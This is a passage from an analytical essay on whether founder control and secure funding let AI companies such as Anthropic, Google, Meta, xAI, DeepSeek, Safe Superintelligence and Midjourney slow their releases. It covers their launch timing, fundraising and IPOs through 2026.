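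FTX, Anthropic's main backer, collapsed in November 2022, the same month ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic raised about $300 million from Google and, in March 2023, released Claude to the public. It said the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, so a release would do less to speed up the race. The timing could also reflect a need to show new investors a product after the loss of FTX. Anthropic has given only the first explanation, and no document contradicts it.

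TechCrunch reported in April 2023, citing a leaked investor presentation, that Anthropic wanted to raise as much as $5 billion over two years to build a model ten times as capable as any then available. Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch. It was asking for money on the promise of reaching the frontier, so its investors would have reason to be disappointed if it later chose to stay behind.

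In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, whose largest version beat the leading OpenAI model on many standard tests. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's top lawyer, told Time that spring that there was "a very clear economic advantage to time in the market" with the best model, but that more time spent testing made the company more confident that a launch would be safe. He said the founders had designed the company's structure so that nobody could force them to launch a model they were unsure about.

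Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could elect one director at first, and it gained the right to elect more as the company passed agreed fundraising milestones. Raising capital thus increased the trustees' formal power but also made the company more dependent on investors. Israel doubted that the directors the trustees chose could act as drastically as OpenAI's had, because those directors also had legal duties to stockholders.

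Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit research group, told Time he thought Anthropic's "overwhelming priority" was to keep up at the frontier. He asked what its board would do when the money ran out.

### Restricting Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic again kept a strong model from most customers when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to a group of large technology companies, banks and maintainers of important software so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. It offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

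This is better evidence of restraint than a long gap between launches, because Anthropic had a working model that many customers would have bought. The terms also match Anthropic's stated reason, since they favoured organisations that could use the model for defence.

The restriction probably hurt Anthropic less than it seems. A large model takes a lot of computing power to run, and Anthropic had little to spare, so serving the whole public might have worsened service for other customers. The programme also gave some of the world's largest companies access to Anthropic's best model two months before Anthropic filed for an IPO. No document shows that either consideration drove the decision. A restricted launch also slows releases without slowing research, since Anthropic's staff could still use the model to build the next one.

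### Buying computers before the revenue arrives

Anthropic has to order computing power a year or more before it knows how many customers will pay for it. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei said that if he bought $1 trillion of computing a year, expecting revenue to keep growing tenfold, and revenue came in at $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. If he bought too little, Anthropic would have to turn customers away and might fall behind.

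Amodei presented this as a reason to spend cautiously, and his plan to assume slow growth is consistent with that. But such orders also make it more expensive to delay a product later, and Anthropic's commitments have since grown to about $900 billion.

In June 2026, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said that the cost of training models was driving companies like Anthropic to go public, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market* (2026). Her remark is about as good evidence of why Anthropic listed as a public statement can provide.

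The blogger Kyars (2026) suggests that Anthropic also chose an IPO because it was the only way to raise so much without giving Microsoft, Google and Amazon even more power over the company. This is plausible, but Google and Microsoft were among the buyers of Anthropic's non-voting shares in November, so the company did not avoid their money entirely.

While preparing its IPO, Anthropic called for the industry to slow down. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," Amodei wrote on 12 September, and he promised outside evaluators permanent access inside the company. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reports this alongside the company's pursuit of a $2 trillion valuation. Investors eventually valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Amodei could sincerely want a slower industry and still think Anthropic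 needed the money in case nobody else slowed down. But the buyers of its shares will expect revenue to grow quickly enough to pay for the computers.

### What does listing do to a research company?

In *The real reason not to IPO*, published in September, the technology journalist Reed Albergotti (2026) raises the concern that going public would complete OpenAI and Anthropic's change into ordinary companies. He recalls them as research laboratories driven by the thrill of innovation, with no revenue models or Wall Street analysts to worry about.

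Much of that change happened while both companies were private. OpenAI was selling access to its models by 2020 and reorganising itself for investors by 2024, and Anthropic was promising its backers a lead over rivals in 2023. An IPO adds regular public scrutiny of results to the pressure that already existed. Fortune (2026) warned in January that shareholders' demand for quarterly results could complicate OpenAI's mission. In December 2025, Altman said he was "0%" excited about becoming chief executive of a public company.

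Going public can also affect who does the research. Fortune expected the prospect of an IPO to help OpenAI keep staff, because few people leave just before they can sell their shares. But researchers may be more likely to leave afterward. In Bernstein's study, inventors at technology companies became more likely to leave after an IPO, and those who stayed produced patents that were less original.

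Anthropic's founders have enough votes to refuse most of what public shareholders might demand. But shareholders can still sell, and if that lowered the share price, Anthropic would raise less money from each new share it sold and its employees' shares would be worth less.

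## Have Google, Meta and Musk's AI company used their security to go slowly?

Google, Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have mostly not used their security to go slowly. Their founders had the votes to choose a slow pace, and Google and Meta also had large profits to pay for one. Google's and Meta's founders waited years for self-driving cars and virtual reality to pay off, but both companies hurried with chatbots once a rival was ahead. xAI has advertised its speed from the start.

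### Google holds back a chatbot

Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021, eighteen months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In 2022 Google let some users try a few narrow demonstrations, but the public could not chat freely with the model.

The Wall Street Journal reported that two Google researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had asked to release an earlier chatbot and that executives had refused, citing the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both left in 2021 to start their own chatbot company. Google's caution turned out to be expensive, because in 2024 it reportedly spent $2.7 billion on a deal that brought them back.

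In December 2022, when ChatGPT was already popular, an employee asked at a staff meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI work, answered that the company had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. They worried about answers that sounded right but were wrong, and Gizmodo adds that they feared such mistakes would damage trust in Google's other products. But Dean also said Google was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products", Entrepreneur reports.

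These reasons would apply to any large company, whoever controlled it. OpenAI had no search engine whose reputation a bad chatbot could harm. Google also had a financial reason to wait. It earns most of its money from advertising, much of it beside search results, and a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for ads. Executives who only wanted to protect current profits might have waited too.

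Google also lost few customers by delaying while nobody else offered the public a comparable chatbot. It announced its own about ten weeks after OpenAI released one.

### What changed after ChatGPT

Larry Page and Sergey Brin still controlled Alphabet, and it was still very profitable, but its search business now faced a greater danger. Brian Nowak, who follows Alphabet for the bank Morgan Stanley, described a fear that language models would take market share from Google and replace it as people's way into the internet, according to TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times*.

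The founders could have backed Pichai in waiting, but the New York Times reported that management declared a "code red", Page and Brin came back for meetings about the response, and Google created a faster route for approving AI products. It also planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept.

Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023. Bard made a factual mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope in the promotional material, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value on the day the mistake became widely known.

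Google's staff were still unsure what Bard was for. At a meeting in early March, one of them asked why search should be the first big use of models that are poor at getting facts right. Jack Krawczyk, who led work on Bard, replied that "Bard is not search," but admitted that Google could not stop people from using it that way (Fortune, 2023). Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain later that month. Bloomberg reported that Google's head of AI governance had overruled staff who judged Bard too risky to launch. She said senior leaders had approved a limited, experimental release.

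Shareholders may have wanted Google to catch up, but they also sold its stock after a careless announcement, so pressure from the stock market cannot fully explain the hurry. The founders, Page and Brin, had enough votes to keep control however shareholders reacted. Pichai depended on their support, and once they had joined the response he would have found it hard to argue for another year of testing.

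### Google's course to Gemini 4

In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. The combined laboratory released the first Gemini models that December. Two months later Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones. The feature did not return until August 2024, and Google lost some business to rivals that still offered it. Testing before the launch could have caught the problem.

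The same thing happened that May, when Google put AI-written summaries at the top of search results for all its American users. One summary recommended using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Google then limited the kinds of questions that produced a summary. In both cases, it refined the product after the public had found the faults.

By November 2025 Google was confident enough to put Gemini 3 into its search engine on the day it released the model, and it reached Gemini 4 in 2026. Google has done a good deal of product refinement, since it keeps improving the search, email and phone software that people already use. But each improvement depends on a new model, and Google has been trying to build those as quickly as it can. Brin had the security to ask for patience, but the New York Times reported that in February 2025 he asked the staff working on Gemini for longer hours, telling them that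 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity and that the "final race" to human-level AI had begun.

Google's founders have been much more patient with research, according to *SpaceX’s supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, a defence of founder control by Sonnenfeld, a Yale management professor, and his colleague Tian (2026). They write that analysts pressed Alphabet for years to cut "science projects" such as DeepMind and the self-driving car company Waymo, and that the founders' votes let them ignore the demands.

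That article is an opinion piece, but other evidence supports its point about Waymo. Google started the project in 2009, and Waymo did not offer driverless rides to the general public until 2020. In November 2022, the investment fund TCI publicly urged Alphabet to reduce Waymo's losses dramatically. Alphabet kept funding it, though Waymo had also taken money from outside investors since 2020. A listed company without a controlling founder might have sold Waymo or closed it.

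Manso's theory of innovation fits the histories of both Waymo and LaMDA. For most of its history, Waymo was research that had not worked yet, the kind that secure leaders can tolerate, whereas LaMDA already worked well enough to attract users.

### Meta's years of virtual reality

Meta, then called Facebook, bought the headset maker Oculus for about $2 billion in 2014. Its virtual-reality division, Reality Labs, had operating losses of more than $80 billion between 2020 and 2025, and few other projects have required a founder to tolerate losses on this scale.

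Shareholders objected most strongly in October 2022. The investment firm Altimeter published a letter asking Meta to spend no more than $5 billion a year on the metaverse, Mark Zuckerberg's name for linked virtual worlds, and to cut its staff costs by a fifth. Two days later Meta reported lower profits, and Zuckerberg told investors on the results call that "those who are patient and invest with us will end up being rewarded". Meta's shares fell by about a quarter the next day.

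Zuckerberg gave investors part of what they wanted. Meta announced 11,000 job cuts in November 2022 and another 10,000 in March 2023. But he kept funding the metaverse, and Reality Labs' losses grew in each of the next three years. At a company with ordinary shares, investors this unhappy could have elected directors to stop him, so his voting control probably allowed the spending to continue.

Meta also put refinement ahead of growth in late 2022, when its investors were angriest. It had opened Horizon Worlds, its main virtual world, to American adults in December 2021, but by the following autumn even the staff building it rarely used it. In a memo obtained by The Verge, the executive in charge put the product into a "quality lockdown" for the rest of 2022, to fix its faults before letting in more people.

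Whether the metaverse project showed patience or entrenchment depends on whether Zuckerberg would ever have accepted that it had failed. In 2021 he hoped the metaverse would reach a billion people within a decade, which put off any clear test until about 2031. But in January 2026 Meta cut roughly a tenth of the Reality Labs staff and moved money from virtual reality to smart glasses, which were selling well, and Zuckerberg said he expected losses to peak that year. He changed direction after nearly twelve years, without a shareholder vote forcing him to.

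In virtual reality, Zuckerberg also had no competitor like the one Google faced in 2022. No other company was winning over hundreds of millions of people with headsets, so he could go slowly without losing a market, though he behaved differently with language models.

### Llama 4 and a new laboratory

Meta released Llama 4 on Saturday, 5 April 2025. The Information had reported that Meta delayed the model at least twice because it did poorly at reasoning and mathematics. If Meta used the delays to refine the model, it did not achieve much. A version that Meta had tuned for conversation came second in a popular public ranking of chatbots, but the version people could download placed far lower when the ranking's operators tested it. Many developers were also disappointed with its performance.

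Meta denied that it had trained the model on test questions. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist at the time, later told the Financial Times that the team had fudged the results a little and that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. Meta postponed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, and turned to other work.

Zuckerberg reacted within weeks. Meta spent $14.3 billion on a deal with Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. At the end of June Zuckerberg named 11 researchers who had joined from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Fortune (2025) mentions rumours of $100 million pay offers. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI teams, mostly sparing the new hires.

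Meta went a year without a new flagship model before releasing Muse Spark in April 2026. This gap was not a sign of patience, because Meta spent it replacing its team and buying computers as fast as it could. Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) list Muse Spark among a "flurry" of models from at least ten developers in under three months, so Meta had been catching up while its rivals kept releasing models.

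Muse Spark also broke with Meta's earlier policy of letting anyone download its Llama models. Zuckerberg had argued in 2024 that open models were the way forward, but Meta kept Muse Spark closed at launch. In an August 2026 essay, he again argued for open source as the fairer way to develop AI, Fortune (2026) reports. A founder who needs nobody's approval can change policy quickly, and employees and outside developers who planned around the old policy have to adapt.

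### Why Zuckerberg prefers to overspend

On a podcast in September 2025, Zuckerberg accepted that AI spending might be a bubble and that Meta could end up "misspending a couple hundred billion dollars". But he said that if Meta prepared for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to arrive in five years and it came in three, the company would be badly placed for what he expects to be the most important technology in history (Fortune, 2025). He thought the risk for "a company like Meta" was "probably in not being aggressive enough" (Sherwood News).

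The argument works best for a rich company. Suppose that building early wastes $200 billion if superintelligence is slow to arrive, and that building late loses $1 trillion of business if it comes soon. Building early is then the better bet if the chance of it coming soon is above one in six. A smaller company worth $500 billion might go bankrupt if it wasted the same $200 billion. In that case it would lose the full $500 billion, so it should build early only if the chance is above one in three.

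Secure funding can therefore make a company hurry more, because it can survive a mistake. According to Particle.news' *Zuckerberg Says AI Bubble Is Possible, Defends Massive Spend to Win Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg contrasted Meta's balance sheet with those of private companies, seemingly with something like this in mind.

But Pichai thinks this way too, and he does not have secure control. He told investors in July 2024 that for Google "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". The leaders of a profitable company facing a new technology may reach this view whatever its share structure.

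Investors' reactions to Meta's spending have varied. Its shares fell about 11 percent in a day in October 2025 after it said spending would grow faster the next year. In January 2026 they rose about 10 percent because advertising sales were strong and Meta forecast more growth, even though it planned to invest as much as $135 billion that year. Shareholders apparently tolerate spending on an AI race as long as the existing business can pay for it.

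By the second quarter of 2026, Meta was finding its spending harder to fund. Daly writes in *The Future is for Everyone Meta* that costs grew 55 percent, the operating margin fell from 43 to 31 percent, and only $784 million of free cash flow remained. Daly sees Meta's AI business mainly as a better way to target advertisements, and suspects that Zuckerberg talks about superintelligence for every person on Earth because a market that large can justify any amount of spending.

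The August essay was partly a defence of that investment, according to Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg announces $1 billion data center fund* (2026). Its critics included Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, who told Fortune that governments should arrange a pause in advanced AI development. No shareholder could outvote Zuckerberg if he chose to slow Meta's own work, but he wants to build faster.

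### xAI builds and releases quickly

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. He incorporated xAI the same month, and it released its first model, Grok-1, that November.

The company has since presented its speed as a strength. Its prospectus for the June 2026 IPO lists four major versions of Grok since 2023 and calls this "one of the fastest iteration cycles in the industry" (SpaceX's *S-1/A*). It also reports that xAI started up the first part of Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, in 122 days, and the first part of Colossus II in 91, compared with about two years for a typical new 100-megawatt site. However, xAI saved time on the first Colossus by putting it inside an existing factory.

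Bad publicity did not slow the launches much. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on Musk's social network X, some praising Hitler. xAI deleted posts and restricted the chatbot, then launched Grok 4 the next day.

Before the merger with SpaceX, Musk had secure control of xAI but had to keep raising money for it. The company raised $6 billion in May 2024, another $6 billion that December and $20 billion in January 2026. Electrek's *Musk admits xAI ‘not built right’* (2026) points out that Tesla, Musk's listed car company, disclosed a $2 billion investment in xAI days before SpaceX bought it. Pressure to impress the next investors would therefore explain xAI's haste about as well as a founder's preference for speed would.

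### Did the merger or the IPO slow xAI down?

The merger helps separate these explanations because it changed xAI's funding in February 2026 but left Musk in charge. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that SpaceX's AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025. After the merger, Starlink, SpaceX's profitable satellite internet service, was in effect subsidising that business, according to Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Financials*. SpaceX then raised more money in its June IPO. If fundraising had been the main reason for xAI's haste, the company should have become less hurried.

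At first, Musk seemed to be using his security to take more time over xAI. In March he wrote that the company "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. The Next Web (2026) reports that he also conceded that its coding tools did not work. Few chief executives would say this about a business they had just sold to their own shareholders for $250 billion, but Musk could because those shareholders could not remove him.

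However, the rebuilding had more to do with staff than with patience. Nine of Musk's eleven co-founders had left by mid-March, along with about a dozen senior engineers, according to *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The last two co-founders left by the end of the month. Macrohard, a project to build an AI agent that could do any office job, reportedly paused because its leader had left. Musk described the departures as part of a planned reorganisation and began looking through rejected job applications for people xAI should have hired.

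SpaceX released new models soon after its IPO. The first, Grok 4.5, launched on 8 July and was aimed more at programmers and office work than at casual chatbot users (Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026)). SpaceX had trained it with Cursor, the coding start-up it was buying. Peers, a columnist at The Information, thought the product useful but "late to the party". Six weeks after that launch, Grok 4.6 tied with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 for first place on an index of how well models carry out multi-step tasks, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026).

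By mid-September Musk rated Grok 4.7 about level with Opus 5 but still weak with images and other media. He expected Grok 4.8 to finish training that week, thought Grok 4.9 might match the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and suggested that Grok 5 could surpass everything (IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026)).

On 10 November, Grok 4.8 was still unreleased, and Musk said it would not be as good as Claude Opus 5.5, which he called "a masterpiece". He predicted that Grok 5 could take the lead within months, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). SpaceX may have spent the two months since September improving Grok 4.8, or the training may have run late. Musk's remarks do not show which, and he did not claim to be holding the model back.

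Grok 5 is a clearer example of a delay. Musk first promised it for the end of 2025 and then for early 2026. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), described it as still in training in May. A company can miss dates like these even while working as fast as it can.

More secure funding also let Musk build faster. Gerut (2026) reports in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that SpaceX invested $10.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, three-quarters of it in AI, and $19.6 billion in the third. Analysts expect the yearly total to nearly triple by 2028, to $197 billion. SpaceX's funding may not stay secure at that rate of spending, since analysts also expect its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029.

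Gerut adds that Musk could not sell any of his SpaceX shares before 2027, so by Stein's reasoning he had less to gain from impressing investors quickly. His company kept releasing smaller Grok versions anyway, which suggests that Musk's own preferences and the competition mattered more than the share price. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because the merger, the loss of the founding team, the Cursor deal and the IPO all happened within about five months.

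### From rival to supplier

Musk made the surprising decision to rent computers to a competitor. In September 2025 he wrote that winning "was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic". In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to supply Anthropic with computing power from both Colossus sites for $1.25 billion a month. By July, Musk had called Anthropic "obviously currently the leader in AI" and admitted he had been wrong, according to ChinaTechNews' *I was clearly wrong* (2026).

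The deal brought in money that SpaceX could spend on Grok, and its AI revenue nearly tripled between the second and third quarters. But chips that serve Anthropic's customers cannot train Grok at the same time, and a founder determined to win no matter what might have kept all the chips for Grok. Musk could still take them back, since either company could end the original agreement with 90 days' notice, though he said he would never cut Anthropic off "in a way that hurt them badly".

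### Would unprotected leaders have acted differently?

The case that control made a difference is strongest for virtual reality and Waymo, where shareholders publicly asked for cuts and the founders could refuse. It is weaker for Bard, because OpenAI, whose funding and leadership were both insecure, responded to Gemini 3 by declaring a code red and rushing out a release of its own.

Meta's spending since 2025 lies somewhere in between. Pichai has made a similar argument, so Meta would probably have invested heavily in AI even without Zuckerberg's voting control. But it might not have accepted such a fall in profit margins, or let the person responsible for Llama 4 spend $14.3 billion on a second attempt two months later. At SpaceX, an ordinary chief executive who had sold shareholders a business and then announced that it needed rebuilding would probably have faced calls to resign. Musk instead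 went on to raise more money for it than any previous IPO had.

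## Which AI companies have chosen to work slowly, and could they keep it up?

DeepSeek, Safe Superintelligence and Midjourney all planned from the start to put research or product quality ahead of fast growth. Midjourney has funded its work from subscriptions since its first year. DeepSeek's founder funded the company for three years, then raised about $22 billion in 2026, including some of his own money. Safe Superintelligence has relied on investors from the start. Apple was also slow, but mostly because its technology did not work.

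### A hedge fund's side project

Liang Wenfeng made his fortune with High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades using computer models. He began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021, before the United States restricted their export to China, according to a report relayed by Fortune (2025). One business partner, who did not take him seriously, remembered "this very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" talking about a cluster of 10,000 chips.

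In 2023 Liang set up DeepSeek as a separate company. He said in 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) that its models had no direct connection with finance. High-Flyer provided all of DeepSeek's funding, according to Dina's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (2026). The Information describes the money as Liang's personal wealth, but the two accounts differ little because he controlled High-Flyer. He therefore had secure funding and control.

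In a 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said he had no plans to raise capital soon. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said, and he named the ban on advanced chips as the real obstacle. He wanted to reach the technical frontier rather than make a quick profit. DeepSeek was the only one of China's seven leading large-model start-ups without a consumer product.

The interview also describes the kind of research that Manso's theory predicts a company with patient funding will do. A young researcher had an idea for redesigning attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the words around it. Liang formed a team that spent months making the idea work. The new design needed 5 to 13 percent as much memory as the usual one. An AI researcher quoted alongside the interview thought most people would lack the confidence to approve such an idea.

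This work made DeepSeek's models much cheaper to run. The company could ignore short-term revenue and still put pressure on its competitors. When it priced a new model slightly above cost in May 2024, ByteDance, Alibaba and other large rivals cut their own prices.

Liang kept turning investors away after DeepSeek became famous in early 2025. Nover writes that Tencent and Alibaba were among those that tried to invest, but that Liang worried outside money could change the company's policy of giving its models away.

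### Why the next big model took fifteen months

DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, in January 2025. Its next major model, V4, came out in late April 2026. The company published smaller updates in between, but this was a long gap for a developer with so much attention on it.

Much of the delay was involuntary. Chinese regulators encouraged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, but the team could not complete a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. Huawei sent engineers to help. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the engineers had more success getting the chips to run finished models than to train new ones. Liang reportedly told employees he was disappointed with the progress.

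Secure funding still mattered because it let DeepSeek survive the failure. DeepSeek had no investors waiting for a launch and no share sale to prepare for, so it could keep working without releasing a weak model to reassure anyone. A start-up with ten months of cash might have had to release the weak model.

DeepSeek does not seem to have spent the time on product refinement. A transcript of Liang's four-hour meeting with investors in May 2026 circulated online, and The Low Down, a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, translated part of it. Liang has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine. In the transcript, he says that hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, hurt users and could be reduced with more work, but that fixing them "isn't a priority". He also says the first purpose of each new model is to help DeepSeek build the next one faster.

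If the transcript is accurate, Liang was willing to wait for revenue but wanted to improve his models quickly. His long-term goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches human abilities. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, cites a source who heard Liang tell investors that DeepSeek cared only about what made its models more intelligent.

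### Investors without votes

In June 2026 DeepSeek closed its first round of outside funding, worth more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). This broke Liang's old principle of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization" (article translated by Sinocism, 2026). Liang invested 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and NetEase, JD.com and the investment firm IDG Capital 3 billion each. A state fund for the AI industry added 1 billion.

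DeepSeek's investors put their money into a partnership that Liang controls, and they cannot sell for five years, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s $7.4bn raise is one symptom of China’s AI cash surge* (2026). Most of them have no votes. Liang had refused outside money because he feared investors would interfere with his decisions, according to 第一财经's *梁文锋出资约200亿冲上热搜，DeepSeek首轮融资不止关乎钱* (2026), which presents these terms as his way of taking the money while keeping his independence.

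Reports differ on how much control Liang has. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek的悖论* (2026) reports that Liang holds 84.29 percent of the economic interest and 100 percent of the votes, but also that the state fund kept its voting rights and is free to sell within the five years. Both voting claims can be true only if the fund's votes are limited to particular matters. DeepSeek has not confirmed the terms, and the article warns that its sources disagree about amounts and ownership.

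The disagreement probably makes little practical difference, because Liang could have given all the outsiders ordinary voting rights and still won every shareholder vote. DeepSeek was worth about 367.5 billion yuan before the round, so 50 billion yuan bought about 12 percent of it, and the outsiders' 30 billion bought about 7 percent. The state fund's stake was roughly a quarter of one percent.

The Chinese government can influence DeepSeek without owning shares in it. Regulators had already pushed the company towards Huawei's chips when the state owned none, and that probably delayed its next model more than any shareholder could have.

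Liang's own contribution also protected him. Because he supplied 40 percent of the 50 billion yuan round, he needed only 30 billion from other people and gave up less of the company. Few founders could do this. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that Liang was worth about $36 billion after the round, more than any other founder of an AI model developer.

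### What Liang needed the money for

DeepSeek had enough cash to cover its losses. The Information reported that the company's revenue was about 475 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, ten times its revenue for all of 2025, and that it recorded a net loss of about 715 million yuan. If that loss was for the same seven months, DeepSeek was losing about 1.2 billion yuan a year, and at that rate 50 billion yuan would last about forty years.

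Liang wanted to spend much more. Three people familiar with his thinking told The Information that Anthropic's April preview of Claude Mythos had changed his mind about taking outside money. He concluded that matching such a model would take far more data and computing power. By August DeepSeek planned to add about a gigawatt of computing capacity, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $7.4 Billion Funding Round at $74 Billion Valuation* (2026). It had also raised its prices for developers.

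DeepSeek also needed to keep its staff. ByteDance and Tencent had hired away some of its researchers, including a main author of the R1 paper. An outside funding round puts a price on employees' stock options, so they can see what they would lose by leaving. 虎嗅网 adds that some of the people who left had worked on video and other media, and Liang had decided not to pursue video generation. But he had not planned to lose the others. In September DeepSeek, which had only about 300 employees, announced that it would hire 150 more, according to 金融界's *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO 计划今年启动IPO进程* (2026).

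The transcript is less clear about whether money was holding the research back. In one answer, Liang says DeepSeek cannot afford as much high-quality labelled data as its American rivals, and that half of its core researchers are labelling data themselves. In another, he says time is the real limit and existing capital is enough to expand as fast as possible. He was asking investors for billions, and the two answers together could reasonably have left them unsure why he needed the money.

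### A second round and a possible listing

DeepSeek began seeking more money within weeks of closing the first round. Fan and Li report that in July it told some prospective investors they would not be signing agreements as expected, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his remarks to earlier investors. A founder with only enough cash for eight months could hardly have suspended a funding round over leaked comments.

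Talks soon resumed, and on 22 October The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepSeek had completed a $15 billion round, nearly twice its original target, and was speeding up preparations for a possible Shanghai listing in early 2027 (TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026)). At the $74 billion valuation under discussion in August, that sum would buy about 17 percent of the company.

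DeepSeek started to look more commercial over the same months. In May it began building a team to turn its models into coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision. In the leaked transcript, an investor asked how Liang would balance AGI research against the capital markets, and he answered, "we want it all". He said that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek could support itself as a listed company by selling access to its models. He also said DeepSeek, unlike a pure research laboratory, had to survive as a business.

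Liang has kept his priorities, at least in public. He told investors that long-term AGI research came before maximising profit and that DeepSeek would probably keep its best models open, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. He also has enough votes to hold to those priorities. Most of the June investors cannot sell before 2031, so they have little reason to care about next quarter's results. But the lock-up does not cover investors he has yet to persuade, and a bigger computing plan would require him to raise more money. DeepSeek went from refusing all outside money to raising two large rounds and preparing an IPO in about six months.

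### A laboratory with nothing to sell

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to make a safe superintelligence and release nothing before then. In their announcement, they promised that safety and progress would be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Many researchers at other companies spend their time improving products for customers, which Sutskever wanted to avoid completely.

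Investors accepted the plan and put in $1 billion in September 2024, when the company had about ten employees and a reported valuation of $5 billion. In April 2025 it had still released nothing, but it reportedly raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, with Alphabet and Nvidia among its backers.

Waiting did not seem to hurt the price of Safe Superintelligence's shares. The company gave up about a fifth of its ownership for the first $1 billion, but only about 6 percent for the next $2 billion. The lab in the earlier example, by contrast, has to sell its shares cheaply because investors cannot see its progress.

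Investors must have relied on something other than releases, probably Sutskever's record above all. He had helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that started the modern boom in AI, and had led research at OpenAI through its early GPT models. The company could also have shown investors unpublished results, though it has not disclosed any. Companies that sell computing power have a further reason to invest, because a successful laboratory would become a large customer. Safe Superintelligence agreed in 2025 to use Google's AI chips.

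Investors may also have expected to recover some of their money by selling the team. Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025. Sutskever refused, which let the company keep to its plan, but his co-founder Gross, then the chief executive, left to join Meta that summer. Sutskever replaced him and told staff and investors that the company had the computing power and the people it needed.

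In November 2025 Sutskever was less certain about releasing nothing before superintelligence. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still saw merit in avoiding daily market competition, because it forces companies into difficult compromises. But he said he might change the plan, both because superintelligence might take a long time to build and because he had come to think it valuable for people to see powerful AI at work. Even if the company kept to its original plan, he expected to release the finished system gradually.

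The first reason is partly about money. Sutskever guessed that AI able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, and $3 billion might not last that long. The second is a safety argument for releasing earlier. He thought companies and governments would take the risks more seriously once they saw what powerful AI could do, and that engineers usually make technology safer by finding and fixing faults while people use it. If he is right, a laboratory that waits until its system is perfect may miss faults that only wider use would reveal.

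When Patel asked how the company would make money, Sutskever replied that it was concentrating on research and the answer would reveal itself. Safe Superintelligence publishes no accounts, so outsiders cannot calculate how long its money will last. Unlike Midjourney, it depends on investors for its freedom from commercial pressure. If Sutskever needed more money after a few years without results, investors who were happy to wait in 2025 could ask for a product.

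### Midjourney and its subscribers

David Holz never had to ask investors to be patient with Midjourney, because customers paid for its computers and the company stayed small. Midjourney opened its image generator to the public in July 2022 and began charging for it almost immediately, with plans that later ranged from $10 to $120 a month.

Midjourney worked quickly at first. It released five versions of its image model between February 2022 and March 2023, faster than most developers with venture capital. It had no investors to impress, so the pace must have had other causes. Image generation was improving quickly, each new version was cheap to train, and subscribers could cancel at the end of any month.

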